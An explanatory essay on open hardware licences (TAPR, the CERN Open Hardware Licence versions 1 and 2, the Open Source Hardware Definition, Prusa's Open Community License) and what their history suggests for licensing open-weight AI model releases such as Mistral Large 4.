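# Open hardware licences and the release of AI model weights: what the CERN Open Hardware Licence can and cannot teach

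## What is an open hardware licence, and what is an open-weight release?

An open hardware licence is a legal text that lets anyone copy, change, make and sell a physical thing, on stated conditions. It applies to the design files (the schematics, layouts, drawings or hardware-description code) used to make the thing. The two best known are the TAPR Open Hardware License and the CERN Open Hardware Licence. TAPR, an American association of radio amateurs, published its licence in 2007. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published its own in 2011 and issued version 2 in 2020. CERN had first looked at existing licences for software and documentation, but according to a CERN brochure, none of them was enough for work that ends in a tangible product.

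A developer makes an open-weight release by publishing an AI model's weights for download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training code and data are included. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them, along with the right software and computers, can run the model. "Open source" implies more than "open-weight", because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also expects an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them met that expectation.

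In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked the public for advice on AI models with openly available weights. Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who works on open hardware, replied that open models are "much more like open hardware than open software". He was making a narrow point about whether officials could recognise an open model by its licence alone. But if he is right, those deciding how to release a frontier model (one near the limit of what AI can do) have almost two decades of hardware licensing to learn from. Whether the comparison holds for that decision too depends on what a licence can permit or require at each step between a file and its use.

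### Copyright, patents, licences and contracts

Javier Serrano, a CERN engineer and one of the three drafters of version 2, describes a licence in *The CERN Open Hardware Licence for FPGA Designs* (2026) as permission to do something that a person would otherwise have no right to do. A licence therefore has little effect where nobody needs permission, which matters a great deal for hardware.

Copyright is the right to control copies of a work such as a text, a drawing or a computer program. It arises automatically and costs nothing. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but the inventor has to apply for it. Applying is slow and expensive, and many hardware designers never do it.

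Copyright fits software better than hardware because, in the United States and many other countries, it excludes useful objects. The *Open Source Hardware FAQ* from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), a non-profit that certifies open designs, offers a rule of thumb that a machine's servos, arms and sensors are useful, while flames painted on its side are creative. Copyright therefore probably covers the drawings of a robot arm but not the arm. Copying the drawings requires permission, but buying the arm, measuring it and drawing new plans probably does not, unless a patent prevents it. Weinberg describes software as "born closed" and says hardware may be "born open". OSHWA's *OSHW Definition v1.0* expresses concern that designers would overrate their own licences for this reason.

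A licence can also be bare or part of a contract. Under a bare licence, the owner of a right gives permission on conditions. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying infringes the owner's right. The user need not have agreed to anything, but the owner must hold a right that the copying would infringe. A contract requires agreement. Each side promises something, and in English and American law each must also give something of value, called consideration. An owner can sue over a broken promise even where no copyright or patent exists. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so a stranger who finds the file elsewhere may owe nothing.

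Hardware licences use contract wording as well as copyright. Under TAPR (2007), anyone who uses the files, or makes a product from them, accepts the agreement, and the parties' promises not to sue one another count as part of the consideration. Under CERN (2020), a person likewise accepts the terms by exercising any right the licence grants. A court may or may not find that such wording creates a binding contract.

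Licences also differ in what they require of people who build on the work. A permissive licence allows nearly any reuse, including in closed products, if the user keeps the notices; the MIT licence for software is a common example. A reciprocal licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Programmers call this copyleft, and the GNU General Public License is the best-known example. Version 2 of the CERN Open Hardware Licence comes in permissive, weakly reciprocal and strongly reciprocal variants. The two reciprocal variants differ in how much of a larger design they require people to share.

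### One circuit board, from design files to sale

CERN's accelerators need clocks that agree to within a nanosecond, and no existing system could synchronise them that closely. So Serrano's team and outside partners developed White Rabbit, an extension of the Ethernet network standard, and published the designs. Its central device is a switch with 18 ports. The White Rabbit project's *White Rabbit Switch* page shows that the main circuit board carries a processor, memories, oscillators and an FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure with code.

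IEEE's *Open source hardware* lists what to publish for such a board: the schematic, the layout files, editable models of the case, the firmware source code and a bill of materials with part numbers. OSHWA requires the files the designer would edit, and treats manufacturing formats and PDFs as helpful extras. One device can need several licences. The White Rabbit Collaboration, for example, intends to use CERN's weakly reciprocal variant for the hardware and FPGA code, a software licence for the software and a Creative Commons licence for the documents.

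Suppose instead that the board carried CERN-OHL-S, the strongly reciprocal variant, which has the fullest conditions. The designer owns the rights and has few obligations at this stage. In its user guide for the licence, CERN (2020) instructs designers to include a copyright notice, the name of the licence and a disclaimer of warranties with every file. They can add a web address where the files will remain. CERN also instructs them to print the licence notice and the address on a visible part of the board, so that both stay with it.

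A research group in China redesigned the White Rabbit switch to lose heat by conduction, after dust clogged the fans of the switch it had installed in a cosmic-ray detector high in the mountains near Tibet. Under CERN-OHL-S, a group like this could keep its new files private as long as it distributed neither the files nor the switches. Once it distributed either, it would have to keep the old notices, record what it had changed and when, and license the changed design on the same terms. Under TAPR's licence, it would also have to try to email the new files to every earlier contributor who had left an address.

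Serrano and Diez Fernandez (2022) recount in *White rabbit* that the group actually sent its improvements back and that they went into the main project. Others kept theirs, which White Rabbit's terms allow because they permit proprietary extensions. Serrano says he cannot impose anything on people outside CERN. He asks publicly funded laboratories why they hold something back, but he doesn't ask private companies, since it is their money.

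The next step is manufacture, when a company that wants to sell switches sends the files to a factory. Under TAPR's terms, this does not count as distribution if the factory works only on the company's behalf. Making boards for one's own use does not trigger a duty to share under CERN-OHL-S either, because there is no recipient. Copyright also gives the weakest support at this step. A factory needs permission to copy the files, but the finished board is a useful object, and only a patent could be used to stop someone making it. Both licences therefore cover patents. Under CERN's, each designer lets others make, use and sell the product under any of the designer's patents that the design needs, and a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the design loses all rights under the licence.

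The heaviest condition applies when a product is sold. In 2022 about four companies sold White Rabbit switches, and CERN bought its own from them. Under CERN-OHL-S, the seller would have to give each buyer the Complete Source or tell them where to find it. The Complete Source is everything needed to make the product, in the form preferred for modifying it. If the designer required it, the address would have to stay visible on the product. CERN's instructions for the weakly reciprocal variant give the outer case of the White Rabbit switch as an example of where it would appear. The licence would not restrict how the buyer used the switch. TAPR's summary of its own terms likewise allows use of products "for any legal purpose without limitation".

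### One model, from training to use

Mistral, a company in Paris, released the weights of its model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It had trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). Training produced the weights, which are roughly a trillion numbers, and the model uses about 50 billion of them to process any one fragment of text. A release licence plays no part at this stage, since Mistral held the only copy of the weights and could have kept them private.

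On 6 October Mistral opened a hosted preview of Large 4 and promised to release the weights at the end of the month. In a hosted preview, customers send text to the developer's machines and get an answer back. The weights stay on those machines, so the developer can change the model or cut off a customer at any time. Mistral used the preview period for three more weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. This raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, from 28 to 41 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

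On 29 October, Mistral published the improved weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under an adapted MIT licence. People may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, for money or not, and those who pass the weights on need only include the licence notice. The one large exception is that a company that sells "Model as a Service" needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers businesses that let outsiders access the model over a network and largely control its inputs, settings or training data. A firm that builds the model into a fixed function of its own software does not need the separate licence. Cornelißen finds it unclear whether products in which customers can type almost anything need one, because the licence does not define "meaningful control over the inputs".

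Other developers set different conditions. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement only from groups with revenue of 20 million dollars or more, but asks very large products to display the model's name. Some releases carry no such terms. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists several from September 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence.

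Users can modify a downloaded model by training it further, much as they would redesign open hardware. A hospital, for example, could train Large 4 on its own records and either keep the new weights private or publish them under Mistral's notice. Mistral chose not to write a reciprocal licence, which would have required the hospital to share the new weights if it passed them on.

The file that a user downloads works once software loads it onto a suitable computer, without any manufacturing. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, and a compressed version needs four. Most teams will therefore rent a data centre or use a hosting company, and hosting companies are the businesses that need Mistral's separate licence.

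Mistral has noticed that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Customers of its hosted service will get the tighter version automatically, but people who run their own copy will get it only if they download the new weights.

### Five kinds of condition

The terms in these two stories, and most others that a release can carry, fall into five kinds.

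| Kind of condition | What the recipient must do | On a circuit board | On a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notices | Leave credits, licence notices and addresses in place | The web address of the files stays on the case | The licence notice goes along with the weights |
| Share changes | Pass on modified versions on the same terms | A maker gives buyers the altered design files | A developer who distributes further-trained weights licenses them alike |
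| Report to the licensor | Notify the licensor of changes or products | A designer emails new files to earlier contributors | A user notifies the developer of each new version |
| Avoid certain uses | Stay out of forbidden purposes, groups of users or scales of use | A maker builds boards but does not sell them | A hosting company does not sell access without a further licence |
| Qualify before access | Pass a check or sign an agreement before receiving anything | An engineer signs a secrecy agreement to see a chip's data sheet | A laboratory proves who it is before it can download |

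Reporting is the least familiar of these. An early hardware licence, version 1.1 of CERN's, went further than TAPR's emails by letting designers name one contact for modified files and another for news of manufactured products. Version 2 contains no such reporting duty.

Mistral's hosting clause is a use restriction rather than a condition of access. A hosting company can download the weights on the same day as everybody else, but it needs a licence from Mistral to sell one kind of service with them. The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for licences, rules out terms that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence with such a clause fails it.

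A check before download, usually called gated access, also differs from the other conditions in its timing. The developer applies it while still holding the only copy. A duty to keep notices, share changes, report or avoid a use falls on somebody who already has the file. It works only if that person complies, or if the licensor has a right to enforce it and finds out about the breach. Once an approved recipient leaks the weights, the developer has to rely on the other conditions again.

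## Which conditions did the hardware community accept as open, and which did it reject?

Hardware designers debated most of these conditions between 2007 and 2013 and reached much the same conclusions as programmers had before them. They accepted requirements to keep notices and share changes, but rejected limits on who may use a design and for what, including limits on selling. Reporting requirements were harder to settle because CERN had wanted from the start to know where its designs went. It eventually made one kind of report voluntary and dropped the requirement to make the other. Limits on selling returned in December 2025, when a 3D printer maker published design files that nobody may use to sell printers without its agreement.

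### TAPR's two drafts, 2007

In 2005 TAPR began helping a group of radio amateurs who were spending their spare time developing software-defined radios, which use code for much of what circuits used to do. According to OSHWA's *Brief History of Open Source Hardware Organizations and Definitions*, they feared that companies would take over the results, and they asked TAPR for a licence that would prevent it. John Ackermann, a radio amateur and a lawyer who specialises in software licensing, wrote two. His Open Hardware License let a company sell products based on the amateurs' work but required it to publish the design files, including any improvements it had made. His Noncommercial Hardware License had the same terms, plus limits that ruled out profit.

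TAPR released both drafts for comment in February 2007. The sharpest reaction came from Eric Raymond, a founder and former president of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). He told Stutz that the OSI's board liked the idea of open source hardware, but that he was "pretty sure" it would turn this licence down (*Raymond, Nelson critical of new planned license for open source peripherals*).

Raymond also objected to the draft's definition of "distribution", the act that triggers the duty to share. He thought it stretched the word so far from its normal meaning that people would quarrel over every borderline case. The final text, which TAPR issued on 25 May 2007, still defines the word broadly, to include giving, lending or selling a product to a third party. A radio club that lends a member a set built from modified files has therefore distributed it, and owes the member the design. The exception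 for files sent to a factory removes at least one borderline case.

Raymond also objected to the reporting duty. Under the draft, anyone who changed a design had to send a notice to an email address at TAPR, and the messages would appear on a public mailing list. Raymond asked what would happen if that address stopped working, and said that open source licences should not create "single points of failure". Bruce Perens, who had written the first draft of the Open Source Definition and had helped to review TAPR's licence, replied that TAPR was only archiving the list. He mainly cared that each change would be broadcast publicly.

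The final licence requires emails to earlier contributors rather than to a central address, and one attempt per contributor is enough even if the message bounces. This deals with Raymond's worry, but it does not create the public record that Perens wanted, because each message goes only to the designers concerned.

Software people also doubted that hardware needed its own licences. Russ Nelson, another member of the OSI's board, saw no reason why designers could not use an existing software licence. In November 2007, Hicks told an OSI mailing list in *Withdrawn* that his group was dropping the hardware licence it had proposed there and would use the MIT licence, a software licence, instead. He added that the OSI's board had decided that open source hardware fell within its charter. CERN submitted version 2 of its own licence to the OSI for approval in 2020.

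The noncommercial licence got little support. The text published by TAPR (2007) barred anyone from making more than ten units in any twelve months, for any purpose, or charging more than the cost of parts, assembly and shipping. Anyone who wanted to exceed these limits needed permission from every designer who had contributed, but owners could use a finished product for any legal purpose. Bdale Garbee, who had reviewed early drafts, described both the noncommercial and the open licence to the members of Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit that supports open software and hardware. His message, *Open Hardware License* (Garbee, 2007), recommended only the open one for endorsement.

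TAPR now lists the noncommercial licence as deprecated, without explaining why. One possible reason is the limit it places on production. In *Issues with the Open Hardware Model*, Perens (2015) later advised TAPR not to accept limits on the number of devices. He also warned it against ending up without a licence to keep producing hardware it had paid for, as had happened with HPSDR, a software-defined radio project. He did not mention the noncommercial licence by name, so the connection is a guess, but a cap of ten units a year would hinder an association that sells kits to its members.

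### The Open Source Hardware Definition, 2010 to 2011

TAPR had decided what one licence should contain, but a general test for hardware licences grew out of a workshop in New York in March 2010. Ayah Bdeir organised it with John Wilbanks of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for texts and images. Bdeir was turning littleBits, her set of electronic building blocks, into a company. People from Arduino, SparkFun, Adafruit and other hardware businesses came. Wilbanks and a Creative Commons lawyer, Thinh Nguyen, explained the legal protections available for hardware. They advised the group to agree on the norms of open hardware first, because the legal route would probably be long and painful.

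David Mellis, a member of the Arduino team, wrote in *open-source hardware definition* (2010) that the group behind the definition hoped to establish norms of behaviour for people who used the term "open-source hardware". He had software in mind, where "open source" has a fairly clear meaning although nobody has trademarked it. The resulting definition is a standard for judging licences and does not itself bind anyone. The group published a draft in July 2010 and version 1.0 on 10 February 2011.

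Under Clause 8 of OSHWA's *Definition*, a licence "must not restrict anyone from making use of the work" in any field of endeavour, meaning any line of work or purpose. Its examples are business and nuclear research. The drafters adapted the clause from the Open Source Definition, where the examples are business and genetic research. A licence fails if it reserves a design for hobbyists or universities, or if it excludes arms manufacturers, surveillance companies or nuclear laboratories, however good the designer's reasons. The clause applies only to licence terms, so the law can still prohibit particular uses.

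Other clauses rule out the obvious ways around this one. Clause 7 bars discrimination against any person or group, so a designer cannot exclude a particular company or army by name. Clauses 4 and 5 require a licence to allow manufacture and sale without royalties, so TAPR's noncommercial licence could not qualify. Clause 9 requires the rights to pass to everyone who receives the work without their having to sign a further licence, so a designer cannot insist on approving each new recipient.

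The companies that sold open hardware wanted licences to allow commercial use, even though this let others sell copies of their products. SparkFun, an electronics seller, called noncommercial licences "not fully open" in *Open Source Hardware* (2010). It promised that others could alter and resell its open designs as long as they credited the source.

The Definition still allows a licence to require credit to the designers, design files in open formats, and a new name or version number for a modified design. A licence may also require people to share modified versions on the same terms. None of the Definition's twelve clauses covers reporting, so when CERN's licence appeared a few weeks later with a reporting provision, people arguing over it had to draw on the customs of free software instead.

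### A proposed ban on military use, 2011

Nobody appears to have proposed that the TAPR or CERN licences ban military or other harmful use. The nearest case comes from the mailing list of GNU Radio, a free software project for processing radio signals. In January 2011, when members were discussing a cheap circuit board to go with the software, Jamie Morken offered to lay it out on condition that its open hardware licence did not allow military applications.

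Jeff Brower replied that community projects already struggled to attract enough people and that a restriction would attract fewer. He asked for examples of successful open projects with such a clause. Morken (2011), in *Low cost hardware option*, gave none, but pointed out that noncommercial clauses were common and already ruled out most military use and much else. He compared his condition to ethical investing, which some people find sensible and others find foolish.

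Balister (2011) answered that none of these clauses was compatible with the Open Source Definition, and quoted its rule on fields of endeavour. That rule determines whether such a licence counts as open source, but not whether a designer would be wrong to use one. Brower's point about contributors is the more substantial argument, though his only evidence was the small number of open projects that had survived. Neither asked whether a licence on a circuit board could stop an army from building the board.

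### The split of 2011

The Definition had settled which conditions were acceptable, but in August 2011 its supporters still disagreed about what to call the movement and whether its licences worked. Bishop (2011) forwarded their exchange to another list under the title *Open source hardware logo repository*.

Perens wanted to keep the name "open hardware" because TAPR had used it for years and it was short enough for newcomers to remember. He feared that if everybody switched to "open source hardware", the shorter name would be left for designs that came with fewer rights. He praised TAPR for not calling its noncommercial licence open, although TAPR does invite people in that licence's preamble to use it for their "Open Hardware project". Mellis and Phillip Torrone of Adafruit preferred the longer name because people already used "open hardware" for devices whose makers had published only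 the interface, which lets others write software for a device but not build it. Serrano proposed using the longer name in formal settings and either one elsewhere.

Perens and Serrano disagreed more deeply about enforcement. Perens wrote that copyright does not generally cover hardware, so reciprocal licensing of schematics was "mostly fantasy". Serrano mentioned a Chinese case in which Lego seemed to have protected some of its designs with copyright alone. Perens was not persuaded, because a large company can exhaust an opponent in court whatever the merits, while volunteers cannot and had to rely on what he called "little guy" law.

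Perens also rejected using a contract to fill the gap. He wrote that people in the free software movement grant rights that others would not otherwise have, and do not take away rights that everyone has by default. If anyone may lawfully build a device from a published schematic, a contract that forbids it makes the design less free than it would be with no licence.

Perens left the group a few days after its second annual summit, in September 2011. According to OSHWA, he said he left because nobody could trademark the logo the group had chosen or enforce the new licences in court. Torrone answered that the public had voted for the logo, that the informal system had worked so far, and that most developers could not afford a lawsuit even with a watertight licence. That last argument is hard to answer, and it applies to Perens's position as much as to Torrone's. But Perens's concern about the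 logo was reasonable. The OSI later complained that the logo infringed its own, and the two organisations settled by agreeing that they worked in different fields.

Perens's opponents founded OSHWA in June 2012, and Perens ran a separate organisation under the name "open hardware". The split did not reopen the question of which conditions are acceptable. His organisation set out to promote practices that met the new hardware definition, the OSI's definition for software and the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms, which together are stricter than OSHWA's single test.

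Perens stopped promoting open hardware in 2013, when he and a partner were developing a handheld radio and worried about cheap clones from manufacturers who had not paid for the development. He concluded that publishing a design under an open hardware licence amounts to giving it to the public domain, which suits projects with outside funding and no need for profit. A Chinese clone of HackRF, another open radio, had appeared, though HackRF's designer told Perens that it had not done much financial harm. The open licences had only partly addressed the fear that brought the radio amateurs to TAPR in 2005, because designers could use them to ask a company to share its improvements but not to stop it from selling the product.

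### CERN gives up on compulsory reports, 2011 to 2013

CERN published the first version of its licence in March 2011 and version 1.1 in July. As an intergovernmental laboratory it wanted to show what its work did for society, and the spread of its designs was one kind of evidence. The licence's two drafters explain the reasoning in a joint article. Ayass and Serrano, in *The CERN Open Hardware Licence*, write that a way to learn how many products people made from the designs was on CERN's "wish list", and that no existing hardware licence offered it. (Myriam Ayass was a legal adviser at CERN.)

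The wish to track designs was also one reason CERN made the licence reciprocal. If companies could pass on modified designs under closed terms, CERN would lose track of them. Fairness was another reason, since a designer who shared a board ought to get the improvements on the same terms. However, a manufacturer has to invest in tooling and stock, and might avoid a design whose improvements it had to share. The few potential manufacturers CERN asked were willing to accept this condition, though that is a small sample. But when Ayass and Serrano wrote their article, 19 projects on CERN's Open Hardware Repository used the licence, and some of the products were in company catalogues. Ayass (2011), in *The CERN OHL*, had counted 12 in September 2011.

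Compulsory product reports did not get far, because somebody soon pointed out to CERN that they would fail the "desert island" test. This thought experiment comes from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system and has to decide which licences count as free. In the test, a castaway has a solar-powered computer but no way to send a message. A free licence must let the castaway change a program and share it with others on the island without breaking any terms. A licence that requires a report to the author fails, because the castaway would break it by sharing the program. The castaway stands for anyone who cannot reach the licensor, for example because the designer has died or the company has closed.

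CERN also did not want to frighten companies by asking for sensitive data. If the designers have said they wish to know, clause 4.2 of version 1.1 only invites a manufacturer to tell them how many products it has made, of what type and when. One reader, who was not a native English speaker, could not tell whether "invited" was a polite way of saying "obliged", and saw no reason for the clause if it was not.

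Clause 3.3(d), as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *CERN Open Hardware License v1.1*, required anyone who distributed a modified design to send a copy to every designer who had contributed to the modified parts, and to any other contributor who had asked for one and left contact details. Unlike TAPR's licence, it made no allowance for messages that failed to arrive. A castaway who could not send copies would break this clause, just as he would break a duty to report products, but CERN still accepted it.

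Complaints about the notice requirement came quickly, and the Open Hardware Repository collected them. Many designers keep their files in a version control system, which records every small change and, if the project is public, publishes it at once. Read literally, the clause required a notice each time. One correspondent asked what would happen if a contributor died or an address stopped working, and what he could do about somebody who falsely claimed to have emailed him. Another liked the idea of required notice but wanted a strict limit on the effort it required, because a design whose authors had disappeared might otherwise become legally unusable. A third objected on principle and wrote that in free software, notification is "a kind request, not a requirement".

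CERN first tried a compromise in the January 2012 draft of version 1.2, which asked people only to attempt to send their changes, much as TAPR's licence did. In *Call for Comments on OHL v1.2*, Ayass (2012) asked for opinions, noting that it might be impractical to send every minor correction to everyone, but that contributors might also see news of changes as a fair return for their work.

The compromise did not satisfy the readers of LWN, a Linux news site, who commented under its *CERN OHL v.1.2 call for comments* (2012). One asked people to imagine such a term on the Linux kernel, which has a vast number of contributors. Another thought that designers might not care about changes to something they had worked on fifteen years before, and that people send improvements back anyway when a project has a known home on the web. Two more warned that the clause would cut hardware projects off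 from the free software world. One said that the Free Software Foundation did not count licences with compulsory notification as free, and the other said that Debian would not put files under such a licence in its main collection. Only one reader suggested that a mailing list might be enough, which was close to TAPR's original plan, and he doubted that the licence would succeed in any case.

CERN dropped the duty from the final version 1.2, issued in September 2013. The critics had argued that compulsory notices become more burdensome as a project grows, and that a single dead address could put an honest user in breach. They had not objected to designers hearing about changes. The practical part of their argument is strongest for projects with many contributors and frequent small changes, and weaker for a design with one owner and a handful of manufacturers. Most open hardware was of the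 second kind at the time, as the reader who brought up the kernel admitted.

Version 1.2 also eased a duty everybody accepted in principle. Version 1.1 required a seller to hand over the design files with every product. Mellis said this seemed to mean packing a USB stick with each one, and suggested giving customers a reasonable way to get the files instead. CERN responded with the Documentation Location, an address where buyers can find the design.

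Another critic had found a loophole in the duty to share changes. Version 1.1 did not say what form the files had to take, so a company could publish an out-of-focus photograph of its modified circuit board and claim to have complied. The remedy was the GNU General Public License's concept of the preferred form for making modifications, which CERN later used in its definition of Complete Source.

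### Prusa's Open Community License, 2025 to 2026

Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer of 3D printers, had long published its designs under ordinary open source licences. On 19 December 2025 it released design files for its CORE One printers under its own Open Community License. The licence lets people use and modify the files and share the results, and lets businesses build and adapt machines for their own use. Selling complete machines or modified versions requires a separate agreement with the owner of the licence. Prusa Research presented the licence as a way to fill the gaps that software licences leave when designers apply them to hardware. Make:'s *Maker Community Responds to Prusa’s New Open Community License* reports that the company also cited patent trolls, who demand money over patents they do not use, and gave the attacks on one of its own extruders as an example.

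Like Mistral's licence for Large 4, this licence singles out one kind of business. It also resembles TAPR's noncommercial licence but has no ten-unit cap. Both fail the Open Source Hardware Definition because clause 4 requires a licence to allow sale.

Make: found widespread rejection of Prusa Research's OCL among open source advocates. Fabbaloo's *Prusa Research Reworks Its Open-Source Approach* (2025), an article in the 3D printing press, described it on the day of its release as "not a true open source license". Two months later, Fabbaloo's *The Open Source Community Continues to Criticize Prusa Research’s OCL* (2026) reported further criticism. Prusa also had supporters. *Prusa Research Releases New OCL License*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, welcomed terms from people who understood the hardware business, and considered the licensor's ability to revoke the licence if someone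 acts in bad faith an advantage.

Weinberg (2026) raised the more basic difficulty that copyright does not cover the frames and other functional parts the files describe. He argues that Prusa was not really licensing such parts when it published them under open licences in the past, because it held no right that anyone needed permission for. Competitors could already copy the parts, and stricter wording does not change that. Weinberg credits the licence with limiting itself to rights that exist, but this means the ban on selling covers much less than a reader of the announcement would suppose, unless Prusa holds patents or registered designs on the parts. Perens made much the same argument about reciprocal licences in 2011.

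The name also drew criticism. In a line-by-line review, *Open Community License v1*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that marketing had long since made the words "open" and "community" meaningless, and that he would have preferred something like "Prusa Public License". ScanCode LicenseDB's entry, *Open Community License (OCL v1)*, lists the licence under "Non-Commercial", the word TAPR had used in the title of its own restricted licence in 2007.

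## How does version 2 of the CERN licence work?

CERN released version 2 in March 2020 as three separate texts. Designers had asked for a permissive option, and the drafters first tried adding one to the main text as an exception. CERN found that cumbersome, so it put the permissive terms in a separate text, CERN-OHL-P, and then divided the reciprocal terms into a strong text, CERN-OHL-S, and a weak one, CERN-OHL-W. The reciprocal texts are longer because they must specify how much of a machine somebody has to publish when only one part came from an open design.

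### The boundary problem

Andrew Katz, an English solicitor who later helped Serrano and Ayass draft version 2, described this difficulty in *Towards a Functional Licence for Open Hardware* (2012). He imagines bolting a wheel with a reciprocal licence to a car with a closed design. Anyone who then sold the car might have to supply the design of the wheel, or of the whole car. Programmers have a similar argument about software libraries, but the Mozilla licence, for one, limits the duty to share to individual files. Mechanical engineers have no unit as clear as a file. The licence might cover the wheel alone, the wheel and tyre, or the wheel, tyre, hub and axle.

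A similar question is how far an open design must document its parts. Katz gives the example of a kit for an electronic egg timer built around a 555, a simple and very common timing chip. Most hobbyists would say that the schematic, board layout and parts list are the complete design, although none of these explains how to make a 555. It is harder to know where to stop with a car. A strict reader could demand the design of the starter motor, then the composition of its copper windings, and so on down to the raw materials. Katz doubted that even Ford or General Motors had that much information.

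Ayass had suggested that people should share changes only at the level of detail at which they received the design. Somebody who changed a circuit diagram would share the new diagram but would not have to explain how to make the components. Katz proposed a test based on availability. If a part is easy to obtain and its specifications are public, so that somebody else could make a working substitute, the designer of the larger assembly need only give the part's specification. He still thought reciprocal licences were a poor fit for hardware, partly for legal and economic reasons, and wrote a permissive one, the Solderpad licence, based on Apache 2.0. But version 2 of the CERN licence adopts much the same test under the name Available Component.

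### The terms that set the boundary

The duties in CERN-OHL-S depend on a short list of defined terms. Source is any information that people can use to make or test a thing or to prepare it for use or sale, including drawings, circuit code and test data. Covered Source is Source explicitly released under the licence. A Product is whatever results from using or processing Covered Source, whether or not it is finished. To Make something is to create or configure it by any means, including assembly, compiling and loading. To Convey something is to distribute it or communicate it to the public.

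A Product can be a file as well as a physical object. To configure an FPGA chip, engineers use software that turns circuit code into a file called a bitstream. CERN counts the bitstream as a Product in its FAQ, so a company that puts one online has the same duties as a company that ships a board.

The Complete Source must include installation and interfacing information as well as the design itself. If the files are in a proprietary format, the maker must also export them to a format viewable with open source software, if the design tool can do so. *For Approval* (Katz, 2020), a message to the Open Source Initiative's reviewers, gives the example of Altium Designer, a commercial program that engineers used for many of the boards on CERN's repository. Under CERN-OHL-S, an engineer using Altium would publish both the Altium files and something like a PDF. People without Altium could then read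 the schematic but not easily edit it.

The Complete Source can leave out the design of any Available Component. Under CERN-OHL-S a part qualifies in one of three ways:

- The recipient already has its Complete Source under a compatible licence.
- It is a physical part that any prospective licensee can obtain, with enough rights and information to make it or to buy and use it.
- It comes with the normal distribution of a tool for designing or making the product.

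The test applies when somebody first distributes the product or its files, so a chip that goes out of production later should still count. The maker only has to explain how to obtain and use the part. For a resistor or a 555 timer, that means little more than an entry in the parts list.

Software running on a processor does not count as a component of the board. CERN compares it to orange juice, which is not part of the design of the bottle that holds it. Svorc and Katz defend this on practical grounds in *Breathe In, Breathe Out*, a 2020 article about licensing ventilators. Many Intel processors contain a small controller that runs its own closed operating system, which the public learned about only after the chips had been on sale for years. If the licence had required all such code to be open, the discovery would have made it impossible to keep licensing designs that used the chips.

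The definition of Available Component therefore determines how far the duty to share extends down into a product's parts. Katz's car example was about how far the duty extends up, into a larger work that includes the open design. CERN-OHL-S is strict here: anyone who includes Covered Source in a larger work has modified it, and the whole larger work, apart from its Available Components, becomes Covered Source. A car maker who copied the open wheel's files into the car's design would have to publish the design of the car.

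The licence is less clear about what happens if the maker buys a finished wheel and bolts it on without copying any files. Mitchell notes in *CERN OHL-S 2.0, Line by Line* that the limits of "larger work" are not particularly clear, and none of the defined terms resolves this case.

CERN-OHL-W, the weakly reciprocal variant, deals with the car more directly by adding the term External Material. This covers anything that connects to the open design only through an interface documented in the open files, and that contains no more of the open design than the connection needs. If the wheel's files describe its bolt pattern and the car maker uses only that, the licence requires the maker to share only the wheel's design. CERN-OHL-W also drops the words "as a physical part" from its definition of Available Component, which matters most for code inside programmable chips.

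### Duties on changing and making

Clause 3.2 of CERN-OHL-S allows anyone to modify the files. In return, the person modifying them irrevocably promises to post the modified files at a Source Location if they later distribute a product to someone who does not otherwise get a copy of those files. A Source Location is a place, usually a public repository, that the person reasonably believes will remain easily accessible for at least three years. Mitchell thinks a duty to keep files online would have been onerous, and reads this wording as a way to avoid imposing one. The person needs to hold that belief only when posting the files, so an unexpected closure of the repository should not count as a breach. But the buyer of a ten-year-old instrument may find that the address no longer works.

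Clause 3.3 requires people to keep notices, record changes and use the same licence. They may delete a notice if it applies only to something they have removed. In its user guide, CERN suggests recording changes in a file called CHANGES.txt and gives a sample entry about removing a power converter that the design no longer needed. Mitchell remarks that open software licences have long required such records and that people often ignore the requirement.

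Anyone who distributes modified files becomes a Licensor of the new version, with the same standing towards later users as the first designer has towards them.

Clause 4 requires everyone who makes and distributes products to supply the Complete Source, even if they changed nothing. They have to supply it only to their own recipients, so a company that sells one board to one customer can send the files privately, though the customer may then publish them.

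The licence normally forbids anyone to use a contract to restrict the rights it gives to others, but clause 5 makes an exception for outside contractors. A company may send files to an engineering firm for development or testing on terms that forbid the firm to use the work for itself or pass it on. Mitchell finds it strange for a reciprocal licence to require what are in effect secrecy terms, but without the exception every contractor would receive full rights to an unfinished design.

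### A timing board and 500 units

Suppose a laboratory publishes the design of a timing board, including the code for its FPGA, and asks for the address of the files to appear on the board. A firm replaces the oscillator with a steadier one and redraws the circuit around it. It also adds its own measuring circuit, which connects to the timing circuit through an interface described in the laboratory's files. The firm makes 500 boards and sells them all to a distributor, which resells them to customers.

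If the laboratory chose CERN-OHL-S, the firm has to license the design of the whole board under that licence, including its measuring circuit. It can leave out the designs of the new oscillator, the processor and the connectors, because anyone can buy them. It must either give the distributor the files or say where they are, and the address on each board should now lead to the modified version. The firm does not have to send the laboratory a report, a payment or a copy of the changes. It can sell the boards at any price, but a competitor who obtains the files may make the same board.

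The firm's duty under clause 4 is to its own recipient, the distributor. The distributor also distributes products, so on the wording of the licence it owes each customer the same information. But a distributor who has never handled the files may not be legally bound by that wording. CERN concedes that when a board changes hands many times, it cannot enforce the duty on everyone in the chain without a much more complicated licence and many extra contracts. It relies instead on the printed address, which the final customer can read even if nobody earlier in the chain passed on any files.

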